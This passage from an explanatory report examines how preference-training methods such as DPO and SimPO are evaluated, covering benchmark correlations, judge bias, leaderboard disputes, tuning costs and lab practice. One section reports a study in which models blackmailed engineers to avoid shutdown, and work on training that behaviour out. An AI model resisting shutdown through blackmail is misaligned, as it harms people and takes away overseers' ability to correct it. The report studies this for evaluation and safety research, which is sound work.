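| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.815 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.936 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| IFEval, lenient marking | 0.919 | 0.893 |

AlpacaEval 2's correlation with the human ranking fell from 0.98 to 0.746, too large a drop for the small number of models to explain. The approximate 95% intervals, 0.96 to 0.99 for the original figure and 0.48 to 0.89 for the new one, don't overlap. Length control no longer improved the correlation, which was 0.761 without it, but the difference is too small to show that length control did harm. Arena-Hard held up better, perhaps partly because its prompts come from Chatbot Arena. IFEval, which needs no judge, did about as well as Arena-Hard.

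Some of AlpacaEval 2's mistakes were large. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest length-controlled win rate of the 23 models, 57.0, but was 41st on Chatbot Arena. Voters there ranked Llama 3.1 405B 22nd and Gemma-2-9B 74th, but Gemma scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, 44.9 to 39.2.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the correlations fell because the newer models are stronger and harder to rank. Their published scores support this. For the 12 models that voters ranked highest, those scores give a correlation with the style-controlled ranking of only about 0.34 for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 0.62 for Arena-Hard. Twelve models give only a rough estimate, but much of the agreement across all 23 models clearly comes from separating strong models from weak ones.

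### Why a high correlation says little about two training methods

Suppose we take ten starting models of very different strength and train each with two methods, A and B. Voters slightly prefer the A version every time. A benchmark puts the ten starting models in the right order but ranks B above A in all ten pairs. Each of the 20 models is then one place away from its correct rank, and the rank correlation is

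$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 20}{20 \times 399} = 0.985,$$

where $d$ is the error in a model's rank and $n$ is the number of models. This benchmark would match AlpacaEval's 0.98 while being wrong about every comparison between methods.

Random errors have a similar effect. Suppose each model's benchmark rating equals its true rating plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 30 Elo points. The error in the difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of about 42 points. The table shows how often the benchmark would put two models in the right order.

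| True gap in Elo points | Share of human votes for the better model | Chance that the benchmark picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 55% |
| 20 | 52.9% | 68% |
| 40 | 55.7% | 83% |
| 100 | 64.0% | 99% |

If the ten starting models were 100 points apart and the two versions of each were 5 points apart, the expected rank correlation would be about 0.99, yet the benchmark would rank the better version higher only 55% of the time.

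Published leads between methods fall in the upper part of this table. SimPO's 4.6-point lead over DPO on Gemma converts to about 38 Elo points under the Bradley–Terry formula. A lead of two percentage points near a 50% win rate converts to about 14.

Researchers who evaluate automatic summaries noticed the problem before chat leaderboards existed. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) warns that a few very good or very bad systems can inflate a metric's correlation with human ratings, and discusses measuring instead how often the metric picks the better of two systems. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds that a metric gets credit under the usual correlation for ordering pairs of systems so different that no metric is needed to tell them apart.

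*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found the same problem in chat benchmarks. It calculated each benchmark's agreement with Chatbot Arena, first for all pairs of models and then only for pairs with similar ratings. For almost every benchmark, agreement fell sharply as the ratings got closer. With AlpacaEval's prompts and GPT-4o as the judge, it fell by 25 points when the models in each pair were within about 40 Elo points of each other, a gap close to SimPO's lead on Gemma.

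Two versions of one model may be easier to compare than this evidence suggests, because errors shared by both scores cancel out. If the errors in the example above had a correlation of 0.75, the benchmark would pick the better model 83% of the time instead of 68% at a gap of 20 points. But the errors don't cancel if one method produces a style that the judge likes more than people do.

### Good rankings from weak agreement

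Judges can rank models well even when they often disagree with people about single answers. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had eight open-weight judges rate pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena that people had already voted on. The answers came from 55 models, and each judge graded both answers in about 25,000 pairs from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

The judges matched the human vote, including ties, in only 44% to 49% of cases. When both the judge and the voter picked a winner, they agreed 72% to 78% of the time. Yet the judges' rankings of the 55 models had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ranking, because many disagreements average out over the roughly 900 comparisons per model.

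The judges were less accurate about the sizes of the gaps between models. Their Elo ratings were off by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge. They mostly rated weak models too low and strong ones too high, so their ratings tended to overstate the leads that voters would give.

Kargi and Salinas trace this to the way verdicts are counted. A judge that grades two answers 9 and 8 records the same full win as one that grades them 8 and 2. If one model is slightly better on most prompts, it collects many full wins, although human votes on such close pairs would be split. The remedy is to convert the difference in grades, $s$, into a probability before fitting the Bradley–Terry model:

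$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta s).$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant fitted to the data and is unrelated to DPO's beta. With this change, the average error fell to 17.9 points, which is still larger than the 14 points that a typical two-point lead is worth. AlpacaEval 2 may exaggerate less because it already uses the judge's probabilities instead of full wins, but its standard procedure doesn't fit those probabilities to human votes.

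A model trained on votes can do better. In 2026, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) introduced AutoEval, which gives new models a provisional rating before enough people have voted. A reward model trained on millions of the site's human comparisons supplies the votes. In tests on more than 40 models released after the training data ended, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and always when they were more than 15 points apart. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because it directly tests close pairs. However, it does not validate GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, and a model trained to predict votes also learns the voters' biases.

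### Human comparisons of methods

The most direct check is to show people answers from two training methods without saying which is which. Such studies seem to be rare in papers on DPO variants, but in the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare DPO's summaries of Reddit posts with those of PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method. People preferred DPO's summaries in 58% of 272 judgments, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

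GPT-4's choice between DPO and PPO depended on the prompt. When instructed to judge summaries on conciseness as well as coverage of the important points, GPT-4 chose DPO's in 54% of cases. When instructed to judge coverage alone, it chose DPO's in 47%, which would have made PPO the better method. Yet GPT-4 agreed with people on individual summaries slightly more often with the coverage-only prompt (70% against 67%), and people agreed with each other only 65% of the time. High agreement on individual summaries therefore did not guarantee that GPT-4 would pick the right method overall.

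The study supports the claim that DPO works better than an older method, but it provides no evidence that later variants improve on DPO. The human preferences described in *Olmo 3* don't provide that evidence either, because the developers compared different data filters for DPO.

A human study needs many votes to tell two similar methods apart. If people truly prefer one method's answers 55% of the time, researchers need about 780 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of a significant result. At 52%, they need about 4,900. At the price in AlpacaEval's documentation, these studies would cost about $235 and $1,500. A study with 100 comparisons can detect only large differences, so a small improvement may be real even if the study finds no preference.

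### What votes miss

Even a large, well-run vote measures what people prefer, which may differ from what is correct or useful. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" because its visitors may respond to surface features more than to accuracy. The original AlpacaEval did not correct for length or style because people had shown similar biases. Developers then exploited these biases in ways that probably would not have worked as well on people. In the length study by Hu and colleagues, people also preferred longer answers, so a model judge and human voters can agree simply because both favor length.

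Most voters don't check facts either. In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. AI search agents checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. About 87% of the claims in ordinary text conversations were true. Models that voters preferred were only slightly more accurate on average, and most of the top models lost points when accuracy counted for more.

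Ranking models by accuracy alone would also work poorly, since a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims. By default, the combined ranking gives accuracy a weight of 25%. Because votes and accuracy are only weakly related, a new training method can win with voters without making a model more accurate, or even while making it less accurate.

### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* questioned whether Chatbot Arena's rankings were fair even as a measure of preference. Researchers from Cohere and several universities and institutes examined 2 million comparisons involving 243 models. They found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions on the site and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Some of the researchers disclosed that they had entered Cohere models on the site themselves.

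To show how this can inflate a score, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The researchers also found large differences in access to data. Google's and OpenAI's models received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Companies can train on the prompts their models receive. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in one model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited.

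LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that any developer could test several versions and that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. They put the share of open models at 40.9%, using a broader definition and a different measure. They also objected that Arena-Hard uses a model as its judge, so the training experiment does not show that Arena data raises a model's score with human voters.

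LMArena also disputed the size of the benefit from private testing. The paper's simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena replied that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also noted that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals.

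That last reply is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference between identical models is unsurprising. But if a developer can publish the higher of two such scores, the published score will exceed the model's true rating by about 6 points on average, and by more if the developer tests more copies.

Collecting new votes after release removes this lucky part of the score, but not the advantage of choosing the version that voters like best. That advantage is legitimate if the developer releases the same version, but Meta did not release its experimental Llama 4 entry.

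LMArena has since adopted some of the changes proposed in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it promised a public list of retired models from June 15, 2025, after the paper reported that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons and only 47 of them were officially retired. Arena's rules of April 30, 2026, published in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, give a model that was tested anonymously before release a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. Developers can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version. The rules don't include the paper's first two recommendations, which were to set a fixed limit on the number of versions and to require developers to publish every score.

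These problems probably don't explain SimPO's rise from 36th to 25th. Meng and colleagues describe entering one model, which they chose by its automatic scores, and it and the original Gemma were ranked against mostly the same competitors. Private testing matters more for the correlations between benchmarks and Chatbot Arena, because it can distort the human ranking that researchers use as the standard. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena is not a true gold standard, but used it for lack of a better alternative.

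## What evidence should a lab require before adopting a method?

The table lists eight checks, covering each error described so far, that a lab could require before adopting a new preference optimization method. It also gives rough costs for comparing the method with DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. DPO training for the 8-billion-parameter *Tulu 3* model took ten hours on eight H100 GPUs, and *Olmo 3* prices an H100 at $2 an hour, so one run costs about $160. The estimates leave out salaries and failed runs.

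| Requirement | Error it prevents | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tuning budgets, with settings chosen on separate prompts | Credit for a longer search or a lucky setting | $2,800 |
| Four new training seeds per method, with paired intervals | Mistaking chance for a gain | $1,300 |
| Two judges unrelated to the training data | Preference leakage and one judge's tastes | Under $200 |
| Scores matched for length and style | Credit for longer or more heavily formatted answers | Under $200 |
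| Checkable tests of knowledge and safety | Unnoticed losses in other abilities | $500 |
| Blinded human comparison | Gains that only a model judge sees | $250 to $1,500 |
| Second model family and a larger size | A result that holds for one model only | $24,000 |
| Replication by others | Mistakes in the lab's own code and choices | Little money, but months of waiting |

The first six checks together cost between $5,000 and $7,000, and tuning is the largest expense. If each method gets 16 settings, running all 32 to the end costs about $5,100. A lab can save about half of that by stopping every run after 30% of training and finishing only the best four for each method. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, the setting that was best at that point on the 4-billion-parameter model was also best at the end. Early and final rankings agreed less well at 14 billion parameters, so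 the lab should keep four candidates instead of one. Judging the runs costs up to another $400.

The lab should give each method the same amount of compute for tuning. If a method has an extra setting, the lab should tune it within that budget, as a user would. If the best value of a setting lies at the edge of the range searched, the lab should extend the range for that method before making any comparison.

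After the search, the lab retrains each method's chosen setting with four new seeds and tests the eight models on prompts not used in the search, so that a lucky tuning run doesn't inflate a method's score. If the lab keeps the individual verdicts, it can compute paired confidence intervals without further tests.

The check on judges may find no problem. The Tulu developers had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model with DPO on each set of labels. On AlpacaEval 2, whose default judge is GPT-4 Turbo, the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels scored 20.6 and the one trained on Llama 3.1 405B's labels scored 21.5, so any leakage through the labels was too small to see here. The check is still worth making because it takes little work and because the risk is greater when the training data contain text written by the judge.

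The lab should decide in advance how large a loss it will accept on the tests of knowledge and safety, because a two-point loss there is easy to excuse after a five-point gain in chat scores. The compute estimate assumes that testing a model takes 40% as much compute as training it, which is the ratio in the study of DPO settings.

In a blinded human comparison, raters do not know which method produced which answer. The lower price pays for enough votes to detect a true preference of 55%, and the higher price pays for enough to detect one of 52%. Both prices are for ordinary crowd workers, and experts would cost more.

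Testing on a second model family and a larger model accounts for most of the cost. Repeating the work on another 8-billion-parameter model costs about $4,800. One DPO run on the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model took 19 hours on 64 GPUs, or about $2,400, so testing four settings for each of two methods would cost about $19,500. A lab that will use the method only on one small model can skip this check.

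### How Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 chose their methods

The Allen Institute for AI documents its choices unusually well. For Tulu 3, it compared several methods on an early SFT model, with UltraFeedback as training data, and averaged each method's scores across the development tests.

| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
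| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO beat the starting model, and the developers adopted it. But they tried it six times and ordinary DPO only once, and its six scores average 54.1, below ordinary DPO's single score. With the same learning rate and beta, length-normalized DPO scored 57.3 after one pass through the data and 53.4 after three. The developers ran ordinary DPO only with three passes, so a single pass might have helped it just as much.

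The comparison found a recipe that worked, which was what the team needed. But it is weak evidence that length-normalized DPO is the better method, and even weaker evidence that SimPO is a bad method.

The developers later compared DPO with PPO, the older reinforcement learning method, on the same prompts. PPO's average score was slightly lower, and it used about 14 times as much compute, taking 28 hours on two machines while DPO took about four hours on one. The developers chose DPO because it used less compute, and said that more tuning might well raise PPO's score.

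A fair comparison of training data also requires equal tuning. The developers trained 70-billion-parameter models on two mixtures of preference data. The first mixture scored higher at a learning rate of 5e-7 (72.7 to 71.1), but the second scored higher at 2e-7 (74.4 to 71.2). A team that had tried only the higher rate would have picked the wrong mixture.

*Tulu 3* tested more strictly, using one set of tests to make development choices and keeping a second, separately designed set for the final models. The table shows how many points DPO added to the SFT models on one pair of tests for each skill.

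| Skill | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +2.8 | −0.7 | +4.4 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning | −2.1 | +5.6 | −0.9 | +1.8 |
| Mathematics | +10.5 | +0.7 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Programming | −2.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +10.8 |
| Following instructions | +8.3 | +6.3 | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The gains in mathematics almost disappear on the unseen test. The development test, MATH, often calls for answers in LaTeX, a notation for formulas. The trained models also used LaTeX on the unseen test, even though it wasn't requested, and this often disrupted their reasoning and kept the grading program from finding the answer. The format may therefore be hiding some real ability. Other results are noisy because the unseen programming test has only 148 problems.

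The unseen tests also reversed a result on chat. The finished 8-billion-parameter Tulu model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 34.5 to 24.2 on AlpacaEval 2, which the developers had used throughout, but lost 32.7 to 38.5 on HREF, an unseen test of everyday requests. The 70-billion-parameter Tulu model also led on AlpacaEval 2 and trailed on HREF.

The HREF paper suggests that the two tests contain different kinds of requests. The judge's preference for its own model family could also play a part, because HREF uses Llama 3.1 Instruct models as both judge and baseline. The judge was chosen by comparing several candidates' verdicts with human verdicts on answers from 16 models. The final procedure agreed with the majority of raters 69.4% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (67%). Choosing a judge this way is good practice, but it does not rule out a bias towards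 one family.

For Olmo 3, the team kept DPO and concentrated on the data. It varied the learning rate, the number of preference pairs and the permitted difference in length, and compared nine hand-made mixtures of prompts with a random sample. Intuition was unreliable, since adding programming prompts lowered the programming scores. The team chose among the trained models by their average score on the development tests and by reading their answers.

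They also measured how DPO affected the finished model. On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, reinforcement learning directly after SFT gave an average score of 71.9, while adding DPO in between gave 74.1. Each figure comes from one run. Other labs could run the same comparison, because a preference method that looks better on its own may no longer help after the next training stage.

An unseen test can also show a gain that the development test misses. After DPO, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's score on IFEval fell from 87.7 to 87.3. On IFBench, which the team had not used during development, its score rose from 29.7 to 36.3. A score near 88 leaves little room for improvement, so IFEval could no longer measure progress well.

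### Training on cases like the test

Unseen tests matter most for claims about safety, because a developer who knows the test can train on similar cases. In a study Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies faced fictional ethical dilemmas, and some took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic first assessed alignment during training with the Claude 4 family, its frontier models at the time, and this behaviour was one of several problems that emerged.

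*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared ways to train such behaviour out of older Claude models. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the test requires the model to act rather than advise. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

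A lab with only the original test would have counted the direct training as a success, but the audits showed that the improvement was narrow. The model may have learned how to respond to a familiar kind of story instead of learning a general rule. A test loses much of its value as evidence once developers train on cases that resemble it. It also loses some value when they use it to choose settings.

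Earlier training can also change what a model learns from alignment data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the values the models were meant to have, before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. This is another reason to test a method on more than one starting model, since two models may learn different things from the same preference pairs.

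### Three levels of evidence

The eight requirements would be excessive for a quick trial and are too weak for a claim about safety. A lab could therefore set three thresholds:

- **Enough to try a method in-house.** The paper's authors ran DPO themselves on the same model and data, with a real search over settings. The new method's lead is larger than the error on the difference, or it recurs across most settings. The code is public.
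- **Enough to make it the default.** The lab has run its own comparison and met the first six requirements. It has repeated the comparison on every model family and size for which it plans to use the method. A tie in quality is sufficient if the new method is cheaper or less sensitive to its settings.
- **Enough to claim that it makes models safer.** The method improves safety on tests that nobody used for training or tuning, and people outside the development team have audited the models. Another group has replicated the result. Win rates on ordinary chat prompts do not count.

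A lab should also require separate results for each kind of risk before it accepts a safety claim, because an average can hide a large decline on one of them. The next table breaks down the drop in the Tulu models' safety scores after DPO.

| Safety test | 8B after SFT | 8B after DPO | 70B after SFT | 70B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Anything Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 93.7 | 69.0 |
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
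| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 91.1 | 94.9 |
| Average of six tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 94.4 | 89.0 |

Do Anything Now consists of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, and XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. After DPO, the models were much easier to jailbreak but did slightly better on XSTest. A developer who reported only XSTest could have claimed that DPO made the models safer.

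SimPO clearly reaches the first level. The SimPO paper reports a lead over DPO in all four main setups after tuning the competing methods, and the models are publicly available. On the published evidence, SimPO does not reach the second level for chat quality. Its largest lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 almost disappeared when another team tuned both methods more widely, and its released Llama model lost about 20 points on school mathematics. None of the studies discussed here includes a blinded comparison of SimPO and DPO.

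Some labs could still reasonably use SimPO as a default. It kept an advantage on Arena-Hard after equal tuning, and it trains about 20% faster than DPO. A lab that found no losses on its own tests could adopt it for the faster training alone. At the third level, there is little evidence for SimPO. The closest result is a higher score on TruthfulQA, which does not test dangerous behaviour.

AdaDPO, the 2026 method that adjusts beta for the chosen answer, also deserves a trial. It beat DPO in 13 of 16 length-controlled comparisons that used the same settings for both methods. But the evidence for it falls well short of the second level, because its best score leads DPO's by less than the likely error, it scores lower than DPO on Arena-Hard, and every result comes from one starting model with one training run per setting. Training each method with four new seeds would cost about $1,300 and would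 show whether AdaDPO has a lead worth pursuing. Its results on three chat benchmarks don't support any claim about safety.

### The case for a lower standard

A lab's best protection against misleading papers is to retest methods on its own models, but an internal test can be as uneven as a published one. When the Tulu developers retested methods, they tried one setting for ordinary DPO and six for the eventual winner. Labs also can't retest dozens of methods, so they use published scores to choose which ones to try. As well as wasting a few days of testing, misleading papers may therefore keep a lab from ever trying a good method with modest, honestly reported results.

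Trials are also cheap and easy to reverse. Each run costs $160, so the first level requires little evidence. A default is harder to reverse because later stages build on it. After the first release of Olmo 3, the team continued reinforcement learning on its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which would cost about $226,000 at the same $2 per GPU-hour. A lab that discovers a flaw in its preference training after such a run has to either accept the flaw or pay to repeat much of the work.

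The objection on behalf of small groups is stronger. A university team may not have $5,000 for one comparison, let alone $24,000 for larger models, and a strict standard could leave the field to a few companies. But careful work on small models is much cheaper. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* used about 235 GPU-hours, or less than $500 at the same price per GPU-hour, for roughly 240 training runs, including five seeds for each of 20 variants.

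Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. In that study, SimPO went from last place on small models to first on large ones. Reviewers should therefore accept a small, well-run study that claims only a gain on small models, and the company that wants to make the method its default should pay for the larger tests. Shared results can lower the cost further. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* released scores from about 11,850 GPU-hours of training and testing, so others can study search strategies without repeating work that would cost almost $24,000.

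Chat scores from model judges are useful for choosing settings, since different benchmarks and judges mostly agreed on which DPO settings were best. No other easily obtained signal did as well, so the proposed standard keeps these scores for that purpose.

Scores used to tune a method can overstate its quality if they also serve as the final evidence. Tuning selects the settings that the judge scores highest, so part of the winning score reflects luck and the judge's preferences. Testing on new prompts removes the luck, but only other judges, people and checkable tests can show whether the judge's preferences were misleading. It is safest to tune with a judge and then confirm the result without it.

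### Earlier cases in machine learning

Something similar happened in image generation. Generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, train one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. Over the next few years researchers proposed many new losses, and most papers reported better images. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) tuned several of these methods with the same large search over settings. With enough tuning and restarts, most reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the original. The study of 20 DPO variants draws the same parallel and suggests that the pattern may be common when researchers modify a loss function.

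In language modelling, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned several architectures with the same automatic search in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*. The LSTM, a design from the 1990s, outperformed newer models that had been reported to improve on it.

In both cases, the older method had looked worse largely because nobody had tuned it as carefully as its successors. Changes to DPO's loss could still be useful, because the choice of loss can matter. Even with equal tuning, a clear gap remained between losses that compare two answers and losses that score each one separately.

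Reporting rules later became stricter. In 2019, NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, introduced a checklist that asked authors for the range of settings they had considered, how they chose among them, how many runs they did and a measure of variation. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* reports that a much larger share of papers in that field now include standard deviations than in 2017.

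These rules require authors to disclose their tuning, but not to tune every method equally. Authors can follow the checklist and still try ten settings for their own method and only one for DPO. Conferences could make such gaps easy to spot by asking authors to list, beside every score in a results table, how many training runs they made with that method before choosing the one they reported.
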